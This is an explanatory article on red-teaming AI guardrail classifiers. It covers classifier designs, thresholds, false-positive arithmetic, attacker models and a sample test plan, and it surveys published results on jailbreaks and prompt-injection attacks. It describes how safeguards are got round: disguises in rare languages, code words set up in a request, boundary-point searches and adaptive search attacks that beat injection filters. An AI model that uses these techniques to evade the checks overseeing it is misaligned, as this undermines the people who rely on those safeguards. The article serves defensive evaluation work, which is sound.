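# Red-Teaming Guardrail Classifiers with Several Kinds of Attack

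## What guardrail classifiers do and how attacks on them are measured

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads what a user sends to an AI system, what the system answers, or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Text that scores above a set limit is blocked. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their large language models because a model's own training to refuse harmful requests fails too often when someone deliberately tries to get around it. The classifiers can also fail, and in red-teaming, people or programs look for these failures by trying to get harmful help from the guarded system before a real attacker does.

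### One request, several checks

Real cases in this field concern nerve agents and malware, so a harmless example is useful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced a classifier system for the company's Claude models, illustrates the system's rules with an example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Suppose that a developer has also banned recipes for mustard, and a user asks for one.

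An input classifier scores each request before the model answers. In the simplest arrangement, which *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested on medical questions, the user gets a stock refusal if the classifier flags the request as unsafe. Otherwise, the request goes to the model.

The model may then decline on its own, since its developer has trained it to turn down certain requests. Against people who know the usual tricks this training is weak. Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts designed to get past safeguards and tried them on a version of Claude without classifiers, and 86% succeeded. With classifiers in place 4.4% did. (The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so 86% is no estimate of how often Claude would have answered a plainly worded harmful request.)

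If the model starts writing the recipe, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a classifier trained to estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token whose score passes the limit. It can't wait for the complete answer because users see the text while the model is still producing it.

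An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss a code set up in the request. If the user has told the model to call mustard seed "gravel", for example, the answer looks like advice on garden paths. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, so it may detect the code. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which uses about 50% more compute.

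The remaining kind of check is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. They point out that the guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Google's open 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many.

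Because the probe takes so little compute, a developer can run it on everything and use the larger classifier only for doubtful cases. This is called a cascade. In Anthropic's version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the final decision used a weighted average of the two scores. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs. Requests that score below the lower one pass, requests that score above the upper one are flagged, and a language model classifies those in between. In both designs, text that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the second classifier, which is important when testing the pair.

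A blocked request can still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a less capable model answers most requests blocked on Claude Fable 5.2, but attempts to extract Fable's reasoning get no answer from any model. A tester who sees a helpful reply therefore has to check which model wrote it. The guardrail checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

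### The score and the threshold

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a platform for running guardrails, sets out one way to produce a score. A language model reads the text and has to respond with "safe" or "unsafe". Before it settles on either word it assigns each a raw number, z(safe) and z(unsafe), and the score is

p = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))],

which always lies between 0 and 1. The system flags the text if p is at least τ, the threshold. The developer can change τ at any time without retraining anything.

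Suppose the mustard classifier receives four texts. A plain request for the recipe scores 0.97, and the same request in heavy slang scores 0.6. A botanist's question about mustard fields scores 0.5, and a question about a mustard-coloured coat scores 0.1. With τ at 0.7, the slang request gets through. With τ at 0.4, the classifier catches both recipe requests but also blocks the botanist's question. A threshold of 0.55 gets all four right, but with thousands of texts the harmful and harmless scores overlap and no threshold separates them, so whoever sets τ has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags.

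Developers choose the threshold in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two options. One gives the best overall balance by maximising the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. The other is pessimistic: it is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier catches all of them regardless of the effect on harmless users. Kramár and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each error: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a "hard negative", a harmless security question that resembles an attack. They penalise a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed cyberattack because real attacks are very rare in the traffic, so even a small rate of false alarms affects a great many people.

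Because τ is easy to move, a catch rate means very little without a false-positive rate. A classifier can catch every attack simply by blocking everything. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports the opposite case, in which OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms on the paper's medical questions but blocked only 46% of the harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks get through.

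Retraining, by contrast, can improve both error rates at once. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked. It said at the time that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained it, and switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure measures only the drop in alarms, which can happen whether missed attacks rise or fall. Retraining does not always reduce false alarms, either. A new classifier that Anthropic added when it redeployed Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding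 and debugging.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical system handles a million exchanges a day, ten of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The ten harmful exchanges are assumed for the arithmetic, but the 0.05% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged that share of a month of real Claude traffic.

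On an average day, the classifier catches 9.5 of the ten harmful exchanges. It also flags 500 (0.05%) of the other 999,990, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, Se the share of harmful traffic that the classifier catches, and Sp the share of harmless traffic that it leaves alone, then

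precision = π·Se / [π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)].

With π at 0.00001, this gives a precision of 1.9%. The same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.95% on a labelled test set that is half harmful and half harmless. Catching all ten harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

The effect also appears when attacks are much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of the cases, two thousand times the rate in the example above, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

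An operator in this position cannot treat a flag as proof that a user meant harm, and will feel constant pressure to raise the threshold for flagging. Each increase lets more attacks through. A red team therefore has to attack the classifier at the threshold used in deployment, because results at a stricter setting are weak evidence of how the deployed system will perform.

### The vocabulary of attacks

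A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give harmful help that its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic mentions odd capitalisation as one real technique. For example, if the safeguards are meant to block mustard recipes but a user gets one by asking in alternating capitals, that input is a jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain. In the kitchen example, the same odd capitals would also get answers about ketchup, mayonnaise and nearly everything else on the banned list. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a complicated weapons process involves many separate questions, and a non-expert, who cannot check the answers, needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The threshold for "most" varies between studies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by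 the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic required detailed answers to every question on its list.

An attack mechanism is the way an attack gets past a safeguard, and a variant is one concrete attack that a tester can run and score. Asking for mustard in Welsh and asking in Basque are two variants with one mechanism, because both rely on the classifier being weaker outside English. Putting the request inside a short story is a different mechanism, and a short story in Welsh combines the two in a single variant. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, which they call primitives, and counted more than a hundred million valid combinations. Because variants are so easy to produce, the number of variants in a test is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses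 it has probed.

A static attack does not change in response to the target. A list of a hundred mustard requests that somebody wrote last year is static. Timm and colleagues also count it as static if a language model rewords every request without seeing the target's replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs requests for a particular defence or revises them according to how it responds. For example, a tester might find that requests in French fail but requests in Welsh sometimes work, and then try Breton. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target, which they call dynamic, because of the cost. They note that these attacks can work especially well on the most robust systems.

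The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains harmful help. An attack that extracts ten of forty banned recipes has a rate of 25%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals met rather than attempts made. In one published comparison, the reported rates of 89% and 31% did not measure the same thing, because the first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and its rival had one. Over 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

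Measuring attacks also requires a judge, a person or model that decides whether each attack succeeded. If the system replies that making mustard involves grinding some seeds, a lenient judge might record a jailbreak, while a strict one would require quantities and a method. Like the classifiers under test, judges produce both false positives and false negatives, and these errors affect the attack success rate.

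### Red-teaming and the labelled test set

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The more familiar way to evaluate a classifier is to collect texts, have people label each one harmful or harmless, run the classifier on them and count its errors. This takes little effort and is repeatable, and it gives a sound estimate of how the classifier performs on similar texts, but the texts weren't chosen to fool the classifier.

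If the mustard classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests in such a set, and the 5% it misses are all in Welsh, it will stop about 95% of the requests from an attacker who chooses them at random. An attacker who notices the pattern will send everything in Welsh and succeed nearly every time, while the classifier's score on the labelled set stays the same. This is why static tests can mislead, and why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts red teams' ability to adapt to the system they are testing as a key advantage over benchmarks.

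The drawback is that the result depends on the red team as well as the classifier. The same report says the outcome can change with, among other things, the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

A labelled set is still the right way to measure false alarms. Ordinary users are not trying to trigger the classifier, so a large random sample of their traffic gives a reliable estimate of how often it will wrongly flag them. The same is not true of missed attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

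## Stating the claim, the attacker and the limit on false alarms

Before the first attack, a developer should write down who the attacker is, what they can see and how long they may keep trying. Otherwise, it is easy to dismiss a successful attack as the work of an unusually skilled tester, or to conclude that the classifier is robust because nobody broke it.

### A claim that a test can refute

Usage policies are rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends that developers turn such rules into requirements on the safeguards, so that "users may not" becomes "the safeguards must prevent". It also advises them to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. Without those details, the requirement is too vague to test. For example, if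 "the classifier must prevent users from getting mustard recipes" means that nobody may ever succeed, probably no classifier meets it, while on a looser reading no test result could show that a classifier fails it.

A testable version might be, "No tester with an ordinary account on the public app will find, within 40 hours, one attack that gets usable recipes for six of these eight banned condiments, while the classifier flags at most 0.1% of ordinary chats." This specifies the harm domain, attacker, budget, deployment and success criterion, and a single successful attack can disprove it.

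The choice of success criterion can determine whether a guardrail passes a red-teaming test. Cunningham and colleagues gave their red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight. Against their final system, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These results contradict a claim that no attack succeeds on at least six questions, but are consistent with a claim that none succeeds on all eight.

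The result depends just as much on who the attacker is. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that got an earlier version of the system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Both results are sound, but they support claims about different attackers.

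In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker concretely, as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Testers standing in for this attacker need at least the same resources and should be more capable on average, since otherwise their failure is weak evidence that the attacker would fail. Clymer and colleagues also record how many harmful requests each tester gets answered relative to the hours spent evading the safeguards. The developer can use this to estimate how long an attack takes, and a claim about that is often more realistic than a claim about whether an attack is possible at all.

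The target questions need similar care, because eight questions cannot cover a domain with many routes to harm, such as malware. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses. If attackers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get it with the rest.

### What the attacker can see and spend

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems with several layers of safeguards, sorts attackers by two kinds of access. The first is how much they see of each component, from its full weights (the numbers it learned in training) to just its yes-or-no decision. The second is whether they can query the components separately, can only tell which one blocked them, or see only the final result.

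An attacker with the weights can calculate which changes would lower the classifier's score for a text. Only a thief or an insider would have the weights of a company's private classifier. Attackers would normally have them if the guard model is one that anyone can download, so testing such a model without using the weights would understate the risk.

Scores help testers a great deal even without the weights, because testers can see whether a rewording came closer to passing even when the classifier blocked it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving this access to red-teamers from the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The red-teamers also received details of the safeguards' architecture, the list of prohibited requests, and versions of the models ranging from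 unprotected to fully guarded. They developed one universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single attack. This is the right access to give when the goal is to find faults, but an attack found using the scores does not show that an ordinary user would have found it. If testers with this access fail to find an attack, that is much better evidence that the classifier is robust than a failure by outsiders.

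An attacker who knows which layer blocked a request can work on one layer at a time. McKenzie and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that attackers know this, and some providers have gone further and offered their moderation classifier as a separate service. Developers can also reveal which layer blocked a request by accident. If the mustard assistant declines in a chatty sentence and the classifier shows a grey box, every user can tell which one blocked the request, and the test should assume the attacker can too.

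An automated method in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* produced universal jailbreaks using only the block signal, which looks like the safest thing to expose. It took about 660,000 queries, costing $330, against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000, costing $210, against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. However, the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and the method took months of research, whereas Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. The research paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, adds that the search triggers a relatively large number of flags, which monitoring across many requests could detect. The result refutes the claim that nobody can break these classifiers from the block signal alone, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a novice with a standard account can't.

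This is why a plan has to state how many accounts the attacker has and what happens to them. Banning testers wastes their time and makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers carry on, tell them when they would have been banned, and add time to their total for each ban. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round bans. If a new account takes three hours to obtain, for example, a tester who succeeds after 20 hours and six would-be bans is recorded as taking 38 hours. Real attackers may also use illegal means that testers cannot, such as buying stolen accounts. For these, Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement.

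*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, assumes a narrowly limited attacker who sends one prompt, sees one response, and has no access to the weights, the classifier or the system prompt. It excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. These limits make it practical to run the same test on many systems, but the score doesn't measure how well a system resists an attacker who reads the refusal and tries again.

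### The classifier alone or the whole system

A red team can attack all the safeguards together or a single component, and UK AISI's principles allow evidence from both kinds of test. The same classifier can look very different in the two tests.

Suppose testers send 100 attacks to the complete mustard assistant. The model refuses 90 of them and starts to answer the other ten, and the output classifier stops eight of those answers. The attack success rate is only 2%, but the classifier missed two of the ten harmful answers it could have stopped. If somebody then finds a way to make the model answer every attack, and the classifier misses the same share of the other 90, the rate rises to 20%.

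In its boundary-point work, UK AISI got past the main models' refusals with a basic jailbreak found by a person. It describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. A developer should therefore rely on the model's refusals less than on any other part of the defence, and should run the attacks twice, once against the system as released and once with the classifier guarding a "helpful-only" model, a version that has not been trained to refuse.

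Testing the classifier alone has the opposite fault, because it exaggerates the danger from attacks whose disguise also confuses the model. Such an attack can slip past the classifier and still produce nothing useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

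When two classifiers are compared, they should ideally guard the same model. Cunningham and colleagues' new exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. They argue that this makes little difference because earlier work found that the classifier has the largest effect on the whole system's robustness. They may well be right, but using one model for both would have removed the doubt. Timm and colleagues test complete commercial systems through the companies' own interfaces. This is the right choice for comparing products, but the results don't show developers which layer stopped an attack.

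### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

A comparison of two classifiers should use the same false-alarm rate for both, and it should be the rate the developer intends to use. Suppose classifier A misses 5% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless chats, while classifier B misses 10% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless chats. These figures reflect the threshold settings as much as the classifiers. If B's developer lowered its threshold until it also flagged 2% of harmless chats, B might miss only 3% of attacks. The ranking can also change with the false-alarm rate, since one classifier can miss fewer attacks than another at 2% but more at 0.1%.

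The usual solution is to calibrate each classifier's threshold on the same large set of harmless chats. The tester ranks the classifier's scores and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of chats lies above it. With 100,000 chats and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes at the hundredth-highest score. A small set leaves the false-alarm rate too uncertain. With 10,000 chats, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

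McKenzie and colleagues calibrated every set of safeguards in their study to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless queries. This made the comparison fair, but they acknowledge that the rate is too high for most practical uses and strongly favours the defender. An attack that succeeds in the study would also get past the same classifiers at a realistic, higher threshold, where some of the attacks that failed might succeed too.

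Cunningham and colleagues used a refusal rate of 0.1%, which is much closer to practice, and other developers can calibrate to the same chats because WildChat is public. Although both systems were calibrated to the same rate, the older one refused 0.073% of real Claude traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. This difference does not undermine the comparison, because red-teamers broke the older system more often per attempt even though it refused nearly twice as much. If the stricter system had also been the more robust one, it would have been impossible to tell how much of its advantage came from refusing more.

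The overall rate of a cascade needs its own check, because calibrating one stage does not determine it. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the second classifier to 0.1%. That classifier could refuse only chats that the first one sent to it, so the pair could not exceed 0.1% on the chats used for calibration. On live traffic, the pair refused 0.036%. Their final system averages the scores of both stages, which removes this guarantee. They measured its rate directly in a shadow deployment, where the classifier runs on real traffic without affecting what users see.

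A limit on false alarms in ordinary chats doesn't protect the people whom false alarms hurt most. Few ordinary chats are about virology, so a classifier could block every virologist and stay within the 0.1% limit. Cunningham and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they calibrated a probe and two larger classifiers to the same rate on WildChat. The probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did. A plan therefore needs a second limit on false alarms, for harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

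### Reporting that others can compare

Even a carefully calibrated result is hard to use if every company picks its own questions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers would report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. Their reports would cover each major deployment configuration, since a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customers.

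The other recommendations are that safeguards become stricter as models become more helpful for biological misuse, that developers reassess them when new findings emerge, and that vetted researchers get trusted access, with extra oversight where restrictions are looser. GovAI also points out that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

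*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is roughly the kind of benchmark GovAI wants. It tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the first set (96.4%) but answered the smallest share of the second (76.3%), and the questions it wrongly refused were mostly close to the boundary. Measuring only correct refusals would have ranked it first without showing how its wrong refusals affect researchers.

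The same study shows why each configuration should be reported with a date. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again in July 2026, weeks after the first run, with identical prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than before, GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. Only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady. Gemini's refusals had also moved almost entirely from the model to a filter in the interface around it, so a red-team result from May would have described a different system under the same model name.

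### Deciding what counts as a violation

Two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide that the data company Scale AI published in November, advises agreeing before testing starts on what counts as a failure. The advice is sensible, although Scale has a commercial interest in persuading readers that they need this kind of red-teaming, which it does for AI companies, other businesses and public bodies.

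Its central idea is to score the request and the response separately. Graders score the request before reading the response, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous. They then score the response by what the user would still need to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while one who gets working code only has to point it at a target. The two scores together set the severity. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

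Separate scores also keep a guardrail classifier's two error rates accurate. If graders could see which requests the classifier had blocked, they might start to find those requests suspicious and count false alarms as correct flags.

Oathout and colleagues report results for six models on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, which Scale ran in September 2026 with a language model as the judge. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. These figures don't measure how often the models refuse legitimate requests, which the guide also counts as a failure. The guide recommends writing each topic in four versions to check that the model's caution rises with the risk.

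### A filled-in test plan

The plan below is for Cruet, an invented exchange classifier. It guards a cooking assistant that must not give out recipes for mustard and other banned condiments.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | No outside tester will find one attack that gets usable recipes for at least six of the eight target condiments within 40 counted hours. |
| System | Cruet 2.3 in the public phone app, with the current assistant. The business interface has different safeguards and needs its own plan. |
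| Attacker | A home cook with no security training, one account, $200 and 40 hours to spare. |
| Testers | Twelve people with some experience of jailbreaks and $500 each. |
| Access | Testers see what app users see: an answer or a block notice, with the same wording whichever layer blocks. They get no scores or weights. |
| Accounts | The company suspends bans. Each ban that would have come adds three hours to the tester's count, the time a separate tester needed to open a new account. |
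| Success criterion | An answer counts if it has at least half the ingredients, quantities and steps that the assistant gives without safeguards. |
| False alarms on ordinary chats | Engineers set the threshold to flag 80 of 100,000 chats. On a fresh 100,000 it may flag at most 100 (0.1%). The gap leaves room for chance. |
| False alarms near the boundary | Cruet may flag at most 20 of 400 harmless questions about mustard allergies, mustard plants and shop-bought mustard. Graders label these before Cruet scores them. |
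| Classifier alone | Engineers repeat every attack with Cruet guarding a helpful-only assistant, and report its misses separately. |
| Search for faults | Two engineers with full access to the scores look for weaknesses. The company repairs and reports what they find, but their attacks do not decide the claim. |
| Changes | A new threshold, classifier or assistant voids the result, and the test starts again. |
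| If an attack succeeds | The claim is false, and the company postpones the release. |
| If no attack succeeds | The claim stands for this attacker, app and version. The result does not cover automated searches, attackers with many accounts or the business interface. |

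## Finding likely workarounds from the classifier's design

Once testers have settled the claim, the attacker and the budget, they have to decide where to start. The classifier's design is a better guide than the collections of published jailbreaks many testers start with, because the developer has probably trained the classifier on those. The design shows what text the classifier receives, what examples it learned from, and what must be true of an attack for the classifier to catch it.

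### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

This approach comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a developer to keep a small secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A hidden list of banned words fails the second condition, because users can see which messages get blocked. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each query meet both conditions.

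They also explain why testers can't rely on random inputs. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who knows where to look may find it at once. So testers have to ask "what attack could possibly defeat this defense?" and try every plausible answer.

A novice using a phone app can't see the classifier's design documents, so testers who use those documents to find a weakness still have to check that someone with only the app could exploit it.

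### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Researchers learned to work this way from several years of mistakes made while trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. The usual attack uses the gradient to calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, makes the change, and repeats.

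*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradient calculation, which left the classifier's weak spots in place. Some added a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the step with no usable gradient, averaged over the randomness, or reformulated the problem. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

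They also list signs that an attack is malfunctioning. For example, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, the gradient attack is faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. Testers of guardrail classifiers can make a similar check by running each attack on the model with the classifier switched off. If an attack gets nothing useful even then, its failure with the classifier on doesn't show that the classifier is strong.

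By 2020 nearly every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks, but those tests didn't reliably find weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to get past all thirteen published defences they examined. The original evaluators had often reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking how the new defence differed.

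Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, wrote down reasons why the defence might fail, and started with the simplest attack. They added complexity only when a simple attack failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

### Twelve defences for language models

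In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models, using twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email.) Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

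The four families of attack share a loop: propose some attacks, score the results, and use the best to propose more. The gradient-based attack calculates which changes of wording should help. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes the attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far from a deliberately varied pool, without any change to its weights. The fourth family consists of attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

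Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Against two of these, a standard static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against the third, reinforcement learning had a 98% success rate and the gradient method 96%. Another three defences train the model on known attacks and did no better. Against one, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and search 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two.

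Two more defences depend on a check kept secret from the attacker, and tests of one of them provide a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full knowledge of how the defence worked, the success rate rose to 95%, so secrecy helped a little but didn't stop most of the attacks.

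The remaining four are filters, and they are the closest to guardrail classifiers. Each is a separate detector that reads text and flags suspected injections. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model:

| Filter | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
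|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

(The medians leave out cases where 800 queries produced no success.)

PIGuard appeared perfect against the static attack, but the search got past it in 71% of cases. It was still the most resistant of the four filters, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. The filters ran at different false-positive rates, so we can't tell from the table which is the best detector. Human attackers also got past the filters, with 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting.

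The filters failed because of their design. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, and a detector that sees such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of innocent text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against casual attackers.

These figures may not carry over to a company's guardrail classifier, for two reasons. The search attack received each filter's confidence score, which ordinary users don't get. And three of the four filters are small models fine-tuned to recognise injections, whereas Anthropic's classifiers are full language models trained to recognise harmful content. The figures are much better evidence about static testing than about any particular product. The two attacks also gave very different results against GPT-5 Mini with no filter, where the static attack never succeeded and the search attack succeeded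 75% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks somewhat too strong. The loop was the same throughout, but people still chose which attack to run on each defence and how to score the reinforcement-learning attack. People and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them were trying and the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search attack beat the other two.

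Newer models show the same gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Static disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise themselves after each reply. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues built a guarded pipeline that stopped every standard attack on one dataset, but an attack designed for that pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

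### From assumption to hypothesis

Testers can turn all this into a procedure. For each classifier in the system, they list exactly what text it receives, when it receives it, and what it was trained on. Then they write down, as assumptions, what would have to be true of an attack for the system to catch it.

The testers turn each assumption into a hypothesis about what the classifier will miss. If a mustard classifier's training examples were all in English, the assumption is that it works equally well in other languages, and the hypothesis is that it misses more requests in Welsh. The testers then check the hypotheses in order, starting with those that take the least effort. They should also record the hypotheses that fail. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually present only the successful attack, so readers don't learn how the attackers found it or what else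 they tried.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because the company has published both their design and their faults. The input classifier received only the request, and the output classifier received only the answer. To make training data, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless requests and answers from a set of written rules. They then translated and paraphrased these texts and combined them with known jailbreaks.

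The developers knew the output classifier could miss an answer in code, so they also trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such an answer. The system therefore relied on the request containing recognisable signs of any disguise in the answer.

The table below rearranges the findings of Anthropic's papers into a list of assumptions, starting with the easiest to check.

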